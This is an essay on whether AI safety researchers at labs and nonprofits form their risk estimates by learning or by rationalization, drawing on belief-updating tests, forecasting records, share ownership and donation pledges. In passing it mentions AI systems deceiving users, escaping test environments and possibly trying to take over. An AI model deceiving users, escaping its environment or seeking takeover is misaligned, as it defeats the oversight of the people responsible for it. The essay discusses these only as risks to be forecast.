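People's risk estimates can change in a predictable direction when they hear mainly from one side. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The host then put counterarguments to him for about half an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and the rest stayed in the same range.

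The book's title left ticket buyers in little doubt about which side its author would argue. If they expected the talk to make them more worried, they should have become more worried before it began. They may not have known how good the arguments would be, though, which could justify some change afterwards. All 89 also heard the same talk, so the result is closer to one observation than to 89. A series of talks would be better evidence. If audiences became more worried after every talk by a pessimist and less worried after every talk by an optimist, they would be giving too little weight to who had chosen the arguments. New employees at a lab or a campaigning nonprofit hear something like this series, with most of the speakers on one side.

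People who had heard little about the subject before moved up by 12 points on average, and people who had heard a great deal moved up by 3. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. Ten is too few to conclude much about experts, but the overall trend fits the finding that workplaces influence the politics of uncommitted people much more than those of committed people. Employees who arrive without a considered view would probably change the most, for good or bad reasons. However, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the survey.

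### The size of revisions

Besides averaging to zero, rational changes in belief must, on average, come with a matching gain in certainty, as Augenblick and Rabin (2021) show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*.

They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and zero when *p* is 0 or 1. They measure *movement* by squaring each change in the estimate and adding up the squares. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof is short. If an estimate goes from *p* to *q*, then movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

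(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

We already know that *q* must equal *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Coin tosses are a good way to check this. Before two tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Half the time the first coin lands tails and the estimate drops to zero, a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. Otherwise the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, a movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty.

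Suppose a lab researcher's yearly estimates are 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. Each of the four changes is 0.05, or 0.0025 when squared, so total movement is 0.01. Uncertainty falls from 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 to 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, a drop of 0.08, which is eight times the movement. The researcher has grown much more confident without ever raising the estimate, as we might imagine someone doing when they talk themselves into a convenient view.

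But a perfectly rational person could easily produce the same record. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that an unmistakable warning of disaster will appear during the four years. If it does, their risk estimate will rise to 100%, and if it doesn't, they will end up at 20%. Their starting estimate is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 40%. If the chance of a warning is spread suitably over the years, their estimate drops by five points in every year without a warning. Three times out of four, no warning would appear and they would have the smooth record above.

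Augenblick and Rabin prove that this problem is general. Too little movement in a single person's estimate is never enough to reject the idea that the person is rational, because one record can fail the test only by moving too much. A rational person who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.1. Someone whose estimate swung between 30% and 70% more than a dozen times would fail. The test therefore detects erratic changes more easily than a smooth drift towards a comfortable view.

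A large panel could detect the smooth slide. If 300 researchers each had separate evidence and the beliefs just described, about 75 should have met a warning and jumped to 100%. If all 300 had slid smoothly to 20%, something would be wrong. Augenblick and Rabin suggest, as a rule of thumb from simulations, using their main test only when total movement across all records is at least 3, which would take 300 records like this one, with movement of 0.01 each.

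The records also have to be independent, and those of 300 colleagues who watch the same experiments are not. If all 300 were waiting for the same warning, there would be a 75% chance that their estimates would all slide smoothly together. It might be better to ask each researcher many separate questions, such as whether a particular safety method will still work on the next model. Some answers would suit the employer and others wouldn't, and the questions would depend on different evidence.

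Moods would be a serious problem for such a panel, because random noise in people's answers adds movement without adding knowledge. In the simplest version of their model, noise with a standard deviation of *s* adds 2*s*² per revision on average. Over four revisions, mood swings with a standard deviation of a little over nine percentage points would add about 0.07, enough to hide the whole shortfall in the record above. Swings of that size are plausible, since one respondent to Bensinger's survey thought mood could shift answers by tens of points. Asking people several times a month and averaging their answers would help.

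Ordinary people may also fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin examined data on more than 3,000 forecasters who followed nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. It makes sense to compare lab researchers with forecasters like these as well as with an ideal reasoner.

Augenblick and Rabin mention a different test that probably has more power where people are drifting towards a known view. The test is whether revisions depend on how far someone is from that view. Suppose most people at a lab say 15%. If newcomers are responding to good news about risk, those at 40% and those at 10% should both lower their estimates. If they are conforming, those at 40% should come down and those at 10% should go up. A newcomer who learns what colleagues think only after joining could reasonably move somewhat towards their view. Someone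 who knew before joining doesn't have that reason to keep converging year after year, though badly measured first estimates can produce the same pattern.

### Good news and bad news

A person who rationalizes should accept convenient evidence readily and resist the rest. A test for this should compare changes in odds, because equally strong pieces of evidence can move a fair-minded person's estimate by different numbers of percentage points. For example, a researcher whose risk estimate is 20% has odds of 1:4. Bad news that doubles the odds brings them to 2:4, or 33%, a rise of 13 points. Good news that halves the odds brings them to 1:8, or 11%, a fall of 9 points. A researcher who went down to 11% after the good news but up only to 24% after the bad would be giving the bad news less weight than the good.

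Researchers who react more strongly to news that suits their employer still might not be doing so to keep their jobs. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. At a lab where good news is a steady trickle of small technical successes and bad news is an occasional alarming incident, staff would therefore make too much of the successes and too little of the incidents. They would look like people protecting their jobs even if they didn't care what the answer was. Staff at a nonprofit that collects a new worrying example every week, and hears of a major advance in alignment once a year, would have the opposite problem. So a fair test has to compare reactions to good and bad news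 of the same strength.

Prior beliefs also make it hard to tell learning from rationalization. In many experiments on political bias, participants see the same study with different results, and they think better of it when they like the result. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that changing the result also changes things other than how welcome it is, such as how well the study fits with what a person already has reason to believe.

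A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that a safety method works, and reads a new study of it. They think the study is equally likely to be sound, in which case it gets the right answer, or worthless, in which case its result is a coin toss. If the study reports that the method works, the researcher should now be 64% sure that the study is sound, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25) is 0.64. If it reports that the method fails, they should be only 17% sure, since 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25) is 0.17. The researcher should trust the same study far less when it reports failure, even with no motive to favor the method. A colleague at a nonprofit who was 90% sure that the method failed would trust the study more if it reported failure, and each would probably accuse the other of bias.

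The political scientist Andrew Little uses a formal model to show that for any person whose wishes distort their beliefs, there could be another with no such wishes but a different starting belief who would reach the same conclusion, whatever evidence they both saw. If that is right, we can't prove that lab researchers are rationalizing by watching how they react to news, unless we also know what they believed beforehand. Even then the problem remains, because their earlier beliefs may have come from wanting the job.

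This objection is strong, but one kind of test mostly avoids it. Before an important experiment, a lab could ask its staff how each result would change their risk estimates. A researcher whose estimate is 20% might think the model has a 75% chance of passing, and say that a pass would lower the estimate to 15% and a failure would raise it to 35%. (These answers are consistent, since 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 35 = 20.) If the model then failed and the researcher moved only to 22%, they would have moved much less than they said they would, whatever their prior belief was. They might have a good explanation, such as a fault in the experiment. But if staff across many experiments found faults mainly in those with worrying results, and rarely looked for faults in the others, prior beliefs would be a much weaker defence.

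Researchers at nonprofits could also write down in advance which results would make them less worried. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 say that practical evidence could make them more worried about one danger, but only theoretical arguments could make them less worried.

### Leo Gao's account of the labs

In 2026 the OpenAI alignment researcher Leo Gao wrote that safety research at labs suffers from extremely distorted thinking, and that people should take this into account when they choose where to work. Asked for examples, he listed several:

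- Researchers have an incentive to do work that improves the product or makes models more capable.
- If a method is working now, they have an incentive not to think too hard about how it could fail later.
- They come to believe that it is good for their company to move faster and win. Gao thinks Anthropic is especially bad in this respect.
- They trust what they can see much more than abstract arguments.
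- They justify their work by its tiny effects on something big, instead of trying something ambitious.
- They overestimate the value of what insiders know, and dismiss work done elsewhere.

Gao's account is unusually valuable because he works at a lab and it doesn't flatter people like him. But some items on the list would distort a risk estimate, while others would distort the choice of research. The second would lower an estimate directly, because people leave out the failures they don't think about. The fifth mostly affects how much good a researcher thinks the job does. *What just happened*, an essay on the recent history of alignment research, makes the related argument that people can justify almost any research by its marginal effect, because the future could go in so many ways that some scenario will always make the work look vital. The essay finds this especially common in AI companies,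 but attributes it both to outside incentives and to a strong wish to have an impact, which people at nonprofits also have.

Trusting what one can see may be a habit good scientists learn from running experiments rather than a distortion, and Gao himself thinks the outside community could use slightly more of it. It becomes a problem when the dangerous system doesn't exist yet, because the only evidence anyone can see then comes from weaker systems.

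The sixth item is the most awkward for anyone defending a lab researcher's estimate as learning, because that defence usually rests on inside knowledge. In reply to Gao, someone quoted a warning about access to secret intelligence from Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg said that people who gain such access soon stop listening to anyone without it, because they keep wondering what the other person would say if they knew the secrets. He thought it took two or three years to discover how limited and misleading the secrets are. Another participant pointed out that most lab employees haven't been at a lab that long.

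Inside knowledge can also mislead researchers by giving them the wrong comparison. One commenter suggested that staff who have seen badly behaved private versions of a model may sincerely think the released version is very well aligned, when it is only better than those versions. A researcher could lower their risk estimate because of real evidence, without wanting to please anyone, and still be wrong.

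Much inside knowledge eventually becomes public, which makes it partly possible to check whether lab researchers were learning or rationalizing. If they lowered their risk estimates in March because of an unreleased model, and outsiders who got the same model in September lowered theirs too, the March revision was probably learning. If the outsiders studied the model and kept their estimates, the claim that the researchers had learned from it would look weaker. This comparison works only for evidence that is fully published, and companies may publish their successes sooner than their failures.

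### Accuracy on questions with answers

Gao offered a way to observe some of these distortions. He wrote that typical lab employees often underpredict both how fast AI capabilities improve and how often "scary alignment failures" happen, and he doesn't think this is a coincidence. Both errors would suit a lab employee who wanted to feel comfortable, since slow progress leaves more time to solve alignment and rare failures mean there is less to solve.

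Someone immediately objected that plenty of other people underpredict capabilities too. Benjamin Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts bears this out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public were the furthest behind, and that AI experts did better but were still too slow. Some of the misses were enormous:

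| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers with papers at top conferences | AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | It seems to have done so in September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | They had $100 billion by July |
| Todd | AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | It scored 94% by September |
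| The scenario *AI 2027* | The largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026 | It was earning about $65 billion |

If nearly everyone underpredicted capabilities, we learn little about labs from finding the same error among their staff. Gao's observation is evidence of distortion only if lab staff were further off than similar people elsewhere, and Todd can't settle that because he groups people by role. The only people from AI companies he scores separately are the leaders, who were slightly too optimistic about the speed of progress, as things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Forecasts from chief executives who are raising money are a poor guide to what a typical safety researcher believes.

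Daniel Kokotajlo's nonprofit and the company leaders have nearly opposite interests, but both did well by expecting fast progress, which counts against a simple story about incentives. *AI 2027* comes from the nonprofit, which is about as alarmed as any organisation in the field. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Shorter-term forecasts were also better than Todd's headline suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The worst miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low.

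Todd's account of his own errors is a good example of how learning looks to an outsider. He says he gave too much weight to a return to the slower trend from before 2024, and misunderstood how steady progress appears in benchmark scores, where going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. A researcher who has learned something at a lab should likewise be able to say what they used to get wrong, and then predict better than they did before they joined.

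Half of Gao's claim remains untested. Todd scored forecasts of capabilities, revenue and economic effects, but no forecasts of how often AI systems would deceive their users or escape their test environments. We would most expect lab staff and campaigners to differ on those last two questions.

### Equal scores and opposite errors

Such questions would need careful scoring, because an overall score can hide a bias. Suppose four of ten possible alignment failures happen, and lab researchers had given each of the ten a 20% chance while nonprofit researchers had given each 60%. A common scoring method squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The lab's average score is (4 × 0.64 + 6 × 0.04) / 10, or 0.28. The nonprofit's is (4 × 0.16 + 6 × 0.36) / 10, also 0.28. The scores are equal even though the lab's forecasts are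 20 percentage points too low on average and the nonprofit's are 20 points too high. Someone who said 40% every time would have scored 0.24, better than either group.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides one of the best track records available. It covers 169 superforecasters and subject experts who made predictions in 2022, and scores them on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups did about equally well. The AI experts had given extinction from AI a much higher probability than the superforecasters, so their similar accuracy over three years doesn't show which group to believe about the rest of the century.

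Existing panels rarely record employers in enough detail to do better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, policy professionals and people in industry, which is mild evidence against strong employer effects on forecasts of AI progress. But "industry" can include people whose work has little to do with frontier labs, and few of the panellists are safety researchers choosing between a lab and a nonprofit.

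Economists have come closer by asking the same questions of employees at AI companies, academic economists, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. In results published in March 2026, the median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual growth of 2.5% in the US economy. AI company employees therefore don't seem to have unusual expectations about growth, though the groups could still disagree widely about the risk of extinction.

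LEAP will survey the same people repeatedly over three years, so it already has most of what a proper test would need. If it also recorded every change of employer and added questions about alignment failures, researchers could compare each mover's forecasts before and after the move. Someone whose forecasts became more accurate after joining a lab would have a good claim to have learned something, unlike someone whose forecasts only became more like their colleagues'.

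Accuracy about next year's incidents can raise or lower our trust in a person's judgment, but even someone who predicts incidents very well could be bad at predicting what they lead to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record at predicting artificial general intelligence itself, which makes it hard to know how far to trust their probabilities. For human extinction the problem is permanent, because nobody would survive to score the forecasts that came true.

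### What a rationalized estimate is worth

If we become confident that a lab researcher's 10% is a rationalization, we should disregard it, but we shouldn't conclude that the real risk is higher. Suppose a reader put the risk at 30%, heard the researcher say 10%, and moved to 20% out of respect for the researcher's expertise. If the reader then learns that the researcher would have said 10% whatever the evidence was, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader should go back to 30%. Moving to 40% would treat the researcher's statement as evidence of a higher risk. Likewise, discovering that a campaigner's 90% is a rationalization is no evidence that AI is safe.

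The researcher's own position is harder, and philosophers have argued about it under the name of *irrelevant influences*, meaning causes of a belief that have no bearing on whether it is true. In the best-known example, from *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen recalls choosing Oxford over Harvard as a graduate student. At Oxford he came to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and those that are true because of how the world is. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation generally accepted this distinction and Harvard students generally rejected it, though both had heard the arguments. He was fairly sure he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard, which disturbed him because having gone to Oxford was plainly no reason to believe it. Many safety researchers could say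 the same about their risk estimates and their choice of an employer such as Anthropic or MIRI.

Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubts that learning how your history shaped a belief should undermine it as much as it seems to. Cohen already had reason to reconsider his view because he knew that able philosophers at Harvard disagreed with him, and it isn't clear that his own history adds much to that reason. By this reasoning, a lab researcher should take very seriously that intelligent, well-informed people at MIRI put the risk at 80%, whether or not a different job offer would have led the researcher to the same estimate.

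Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) is more useful here. She argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, where "independent" means that the reason doesn't rely on the belief in question. You have such a reason if you learn that something has pushed your belief in a direction unconnected with the truth. Learning that you would have believed something else at another university isn't enough by itself, because for all you know the other university would have misled you.

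Cohen had no particular reason to think that Oxford had misled him and Harvard wouldn't have, but a lab researcher may have reason to think that their lab has misled them. If good studies found that people who join labs lower their risk estimates by six percentage points more than the evidence justifies, a lab researcher whose estimate is 14% would have an independent reason to move towards 20%. A researcher at a nonprofit where estimates rose six points too much should lower theirs by a similar amount. These corrections are modest, and neither researcher would need to abandon their view or conclude that the other was right.

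How much a reader should discount the estimate depends on whether the researcher's reasons are public. If a researcher has published the argument that took them from 40% to 20%, other people can check it, and its quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. If the reasons are confidential, readers have only the researcher's word that the evidence was good, and that word loses most of its value if the researcher is found to have rationalized.

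## Whether stated estimates match choices of work and money

People give up nothing by stating a risk estimate, but they may give up a lot when they choose a job or buy a house. If someone says the risk is 10% but lives as though it were 60%, we have some reason to doubt that 10% is their real estimate. Economists have run a similar test on bankers.

### The bankers who bought houses

After American house prices crashed in 2007–2009, many people suspected that the bankers who packaged home loans into securities had expected the crash and kept selling the securities anyway. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined what these bankers had done with their own homes. A banker who privately expected a crash had a strong reason to sell a second home, or at least not to buy one.

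They drew 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securities from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in early 2006, and traced their homes through public records from 2000 to 2010. One comparison group was 400 analysts who followed large companies other than housebuilders. These analysts worked at similar firms and also did well in the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. The other group was 400 lawyers of similar ages in similar places who didn't specialise in property.

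In 2005, near the top of the market, the mortgage managers bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12.1 per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. Chance could explain the gap with the lawyers. The managers were no quicker than the others to sell before the crash. Cheng and colleagues estimate that, over the whole period, the managers' portfolios of houses and cash returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts'. The managers who issued the securities, whom the public suspected most, did worse from trading houses than the managers who bought the securities.

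So most of these managers seem to have believed in the housing market, though some may have bet against it in ways that property records don't show. They also weren't the kind of people who took out the riskiest loans, so their own purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of those loans. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that they generally knew a crash was coming and hid it.

The study by Cheng and colleagues doesn't explain why the mortgage managers were wrong about house prices. People who already thought prices would keep rising may have been drawn to mortgage securities (sorting), or managers may have come to think so once their bonuses depended on it (rationalization). Both groups would have bought second homes, and Cheng and colleagues say their tests can't distinguish between reasons for the mistake. Records from before the managers entered the industry might help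 if they showed whether future mortgage managers were already keener on property than future analysts.

A similar study of AI researchers could catch someone who says the risk is 10% but privately believes it is 60%, but it would be harder. A banker who foresaw the crash could end up better off by selling the house, but a lab researcher who expects extinction gains nothing by swapping shares for cash, because both would be worthless.

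Choosing between spending and saving is more informative. If the chance of extinction before retirement is 10%, there is a 90% chance that someone will be alive to spend a dollar saved in a pension. If the risk is 60%, that chance falls to 40%, and spending the dollar on a holiday now looks much better. But a 40% chance of needing a pension is still high enough to justify saving, and many people who never think about AI save too little. Looking at pensions would therefore probably expose only the most extreme cases of pretence.

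### Reasons that work at any estimate

Job choices offer a better test. A researcher who chose an employer because of a risk estimate should be able to say what estimate or evidence would change their mind about where to work. Only some arguments for taking a job include such a condition.

| Reason for the choice | If the risk is 1% | If it is 20% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current safety methods mostly work, and labs need people to apply them | Do something else | Join a lab | Work outside |
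| If I leave, someone less careful will replace me | Stay at the lab | Stay at the lab | Stay at the lab |
| Stopping AI would cost the world a lot, so only a large risk justifies it | Do something else | Do something else | Campaign for a halt |
| No company may gamble with everyone's lives, even at good odds | Campaign for a halt | Campaign for a halt | Campaign for a halt |

People who rely on the second or fourth reason aren't choosing an employer by their risk estimate, whatever they say, but their choice may still be right. Suppose a researcher's work at a lab cuts the risk by *b*·*p* and their help in making AI more capable raises it by *h*·*p*, where *p* is the risk estimate. Because *p* cancels out, the researcher should take the job if *b* is larger than *h*. People can be careful or careless in judging whether the work does more good than harm, whatever their risk estimate.

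A researcher whose reasons for taking a job hold whether they estimate the risk at 1% or 80% has little need to adjust the estimate to suit the job. If they are fooling themselves, it is more likely to be about *b* and *h*.

### What lab staff say would make them stop

When Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, he explained his reasons in unusual detail, and his risk estimate played a small part in them. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, mainly because a careful company at the frontier can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying the strongest models and sharing evidence of danger. But he said his decision didn't depend on this view. He knows people at companies he thinks are more likely to be harmful, and he admires their safety work and believes it is good anyway.

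That argument has the form of the *b* and *h* calculation, so its conclusion is the same whether the risk is 5% or 50%. Carlsmith concedes that a person who joins a harmful organisation will usually add to what it is already doing. He thinks a particular job can be an exception, but that people have to judge each case separately and adjust for bias. His argument would be more reassuring if he had also described a safety job at a lab that he thought did more harm than good.

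He discusses the objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that would disobey documents like the one he would be helping to write for Claude. If 90% of the risk came from disobedient systems, even a perfect document would address only the other 10%. His choice of job should therefore depend more on the kind of disaster he expects than on how likely he thinks it is. He gave the objection some weight but decided the work was worth trying.

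Carlsmith thought that, apart from losing the freedom to write, finding better work elsewhere was the most likely reason he would leave Anthropic. He also thought Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the AI race at some point. A reader asked what conditions would make that right, and a switch point would specify those conditions.

Holden Karnofsky has come closer to answering it. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, where he led the latest revision of the company's policy on managing dangerous models, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* He is also married to one of Anthropic's founders. The podcaster Rob Wiblin asked him what capabilities in a model should make Anthropic halt and call on others to do the same. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said that no level of capability would settle it, and described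 three situations:

- If there is a strong case that a model isn't trying to take over, he sees no good reason to pause, however capable it is.
- If a model could do unlimited harm and there are concrete signs that it wants to, he would want no part in it, and would have the company switch to safety research.
- If a model might be able to take over and might want to, and nobody can tell, he would ask what a pause would achieve. It might persuade governments and rival companies to act, or they might laugh and carry on.

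The second situation is a real switch point that we could hold him to, stated as evidence instead of a number. Most of the disagreement about AI risk falls in the third, where his answer depends on politics. Someone who thought the chance of disaster was 20% and someone who thought it was 60% would both carry on if they expected rivals to ignore a pause. That may be the right way to decide, but it means his estimate could triple without changing what he thinks the company should do. Predictions about how rivals would react are also very easy to distort, because nobody finds out what would have happened. And he was talking about when a company should stop, not when an employee should resign.

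Karnofsky has also argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. Transformer reports that critics regard this as motivated reasoning. The position is convenient for someone at an AI company, but it would also be sensible for anybody who thought that companies will refuse anything that slows them down. To tell whether the reasoning is motivated, we could ask what he would recommend if companies could slow down without losing much.

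### Campaigners need a switch point too

Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the lab employees' July 2026 statement for playing down the danger. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes him as saying that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

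This is a good argument, and it works just as well at a 2% risk as at 90%. A MIRI employee whose estimate fell from 90% to 5% could keep the job and make the same case. So high estimates may explain less than they seem to about why people work at campaigning organisations. But most people who thought the risk was 5% would probably find other problems more urgent, and anyone who stayed at MIRI with that estimate ought to explain why the bridge argument still outweighs the benefits of AI.

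Campaigners for a halt have said what would end it. The Center for AI Safety reports that more than 50,000 people endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. That is more specific than anything Carlsmith said about when Anthropic should drop out. But a campaigner whose own risk estimate fell to 2% could keep campaigning for years while other scientists decided, or say that the agreement wasn't broad enough. A condition for stopping that depends on the campaigner's own view would be more useful, such as "I will stop if the next two generations of models pass these tests and I can't explain why the tests are worthless."

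### Projects inside one employer

Researchers at one lab have the same managers, similar pay and the same company's shares whichever safety project they pick, so money should affect their choice of project less than their choice of employer. If their risk estimates guide their work, a researcher who thinks AI systems will probably turn against people should prefer to look for signs of this, and one who worries mostly about criminals should prefer to work on blocking misuse.

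No survey seems to have compared researchers' risk estimates with their choices of work and money. The surveys described earlier record employers or broad roles, and a figure for safety researchers as a group can't show whether the most worried ones do different work. A lab could easily collect the data by asking new safety staff for an estimate before they choose a team and again a year later. If the first estimates already differed by team, people had chosen teams that fit their estimates, whereas if a difference appeared only after a year, being on the team had changed their estimates.

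Individual cases fit sorting, but there are few. Evan Hubinger has one of the higher public risk estimates at Anthropic, and *Pacing the Frontier* lists him as the lead of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing, which is roughly the job a worried person would choose. But team leaders also become worried by looking for problems all day, and many researchers join whichever team has a vacancy and wants their skills.

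For many employees, risk estimates and choice of employer may be unrelated. When someone was amazed that people at a company could take its leaders' talk of extinction so lightly, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao replied that this was normal. He said most people care about money, interesting work, pleasant colleagues and their families, and don't have strong beliefs about where their industry is heading. In his view, they avoid only work that looks hopeless. He also said that many people who are very worried about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those inside who care a lot often become stressed and leave.

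If Gao is right, it is mainly the most worried people who choose employers by their risk estimates, and the rest neither choose their jobs by an estimate nor need one to justify them. Safety researchers probably resemble the most worried people more than the average engineer does, but a researcher who offhandedly tells an interviewer "10%" may never have used the number for anything.

### The argument about shares

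A reader commenting on Carlsmith's announcement asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic. His job would include judging what Claude should be like, and he might conclude that it was unsafe to train or release the next model. The reader thought anyone in that position should first make sure that such a conclusion wouldn't cost them a fortune.

Carlsmith agreed that the problem was real and said it had two parts. Shares can bias a person's judgement about whether a model is safe. They can also give a clear-headed person a selfish reason to prefer the wrong decision, because what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. He thought refusing the shares would do much to fix both, though a large salary creates some of the same pressure.

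He decided to accept the shares anyway, at least for now. He could donate a lot of the money, and he thought people who share his values should be glad that some Anthropic staff hadn't refused their shares. He also gave personal reasons. The money would give him security, free him to change careers or pay for his own projects, and let him help his family and perhaps raise children. He planned to keep discussing the question, and to give up the shares if his role or the situation changed.

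His candour makes him easier to believe, since a person looking for a respectable excuse would have mentioned only the donations. His plans also fit his stated estimate reasonably well, because someone who puts the risk of losing everything at 10% or 20% still has good reason to think about children and future careers. But the plans would fit an estimate of 3% equally well, so they are weak evidence for his number.

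Carlsmith also raised the possibility that companies could pay safety staff entirely in cash, keeping their total pay equal to everyone else's. That would remove most of the conflict without asking anyone to take a pay cut. If individuals have to refuse shares on their own, the jobs become less attractive to good researchers who are only somewhat interested in safety.

Another Anthropic employee who holds shares said the shares hardly matter. This person had often argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and had never noticed thinking about the shares' value. The employee added that someone who cared that much about the money would put more effort into their taxes. The employee readily admitted to other biases, including the opinions of friends and colleagues, a secure, high-status job, and the pleasure of being in the know. The employee thought that even choosing to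 live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects a person's views at least ten times as much as the shares do.

A reader replied that people can't see everything that influences them. The employee agreed and said outsiders were entitled to be sceptical. The reader's point is the stronger one, since Jay Bailey didn't feel the money influencing him either until he promised to give it away.

But the employee may well be right that colleagues matter more. Debaters changed their beliefs within minutes of learning their side, with no fortune at stake. Signing a form to refuse shares does not stop an employee's friends from influencing them. Another participant sensibly concluded that researchers should both refuse the shares and have a plan for resisting the people around them, and that pessimists should have such a plan too.

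The employee argued that refusing shares would barely reduce the bias of someone who cares about charity. Suppose a researcher wants more money to go to AI safety and malaria, and hundreds of colleagues with similar priorities plan to give billions to both. The researcher then has a strong unselfish reason to want the company to succeed, even if they own no shares. The employee estimated that giving up their own shares would leave 99% of that reason in place. The argument is correct about the charitable motive, but it doesn't address the wish for money to spend on oneself, such as on a nice house.

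### What pledges and refusals prove

Fortune (2026) reported in January that each of Anthropic's founders was worth an estimated $3.7 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave each of them with $740 million, still a very large personal reason to want the company to do well. The company's later stock market listing has made both the amount they would give away and the amount they would keep much larger.

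Many such promises aren't legally binding, including the one several Anthropic leaders have made to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Some employees have gone further, including the one who defended holding shares, who had made a binding pledge to donate half of them. Anthropic encourages such pledges by matching donations. According to a colleague, relatively early employees could have up to half of their shares matched three to one, and later ones up to a quarter matched one to one. An early employee who pledges half of $10 million in shares would therefore give up $5 million, and charities would receive $20 million.

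A binding pledge to donate equity is good evidence that a person isn't at a lab only to get rich, but it is poor evidence about their risk estimate. It can also add to the pressure to lower that estimate, because a fall in the share price would hurt charities the donor cares about as well as the donor.

The timing of donations seems more revealing. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion in shares, but according to Transformer, buyers reportedly had trouble finding sellers. One forum reader was disappointed that nobody seemed to have done anything interesting with such an opportunity, and pointed out that money saved for philanthropy is useless if the world ends before it is given. An employee replied that many people had used the proceeds of earlier sales to buy more shares through their options, because for tax reasons this would let them give far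 more later.

A donor's decision to wait before giving is only weak evidence that the donor privately expects to be around for a while. Suppose a donor can give $1 million today or hold shares that will triple in five years if there is no catastrophe. If *q* is the chance of catastrophe in those five years, waiting is worth 3 × (1 − *q*) million dollars on average. That is more than $1 million whenever *q* is below two thirds, so someone who sincerely put the risk at 50% could still choose to wait.

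The calculation assumes that money will be as useful in five years as it is now. A donor who thinks the next two years will determine the outcome should give now, even at 10%. If a researcher says that little time is left but keeps all their shares to make a larger gift in 2031, either the claim or the decision to wait needs explaining.

Which groups donors fund may be better evidence of their beliefs than when they give. A donor who thinks the labs are moving recklessly fast should be willing to fund people who want to stop them, including the donor's own employer. A forum user quoted by Transformer predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". The article suggests that MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI are unlikely to get much. If they do get little, donors may be rationalizing, or they may honestly believe that those groups have a bad approach.

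Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to four politicians' campaigns by the time of the article. Two of the four were also backed by a group that Anthropic had given $20 million because it supports AI safety regulation, so such donations don't put employees at odds with the company. One AI safety researcher, whose employer the article doesn't name, reported donating $129,000 to such politicians and related causes in 2025. That was more than they earned that year, so their sincerity is hard to doubt.

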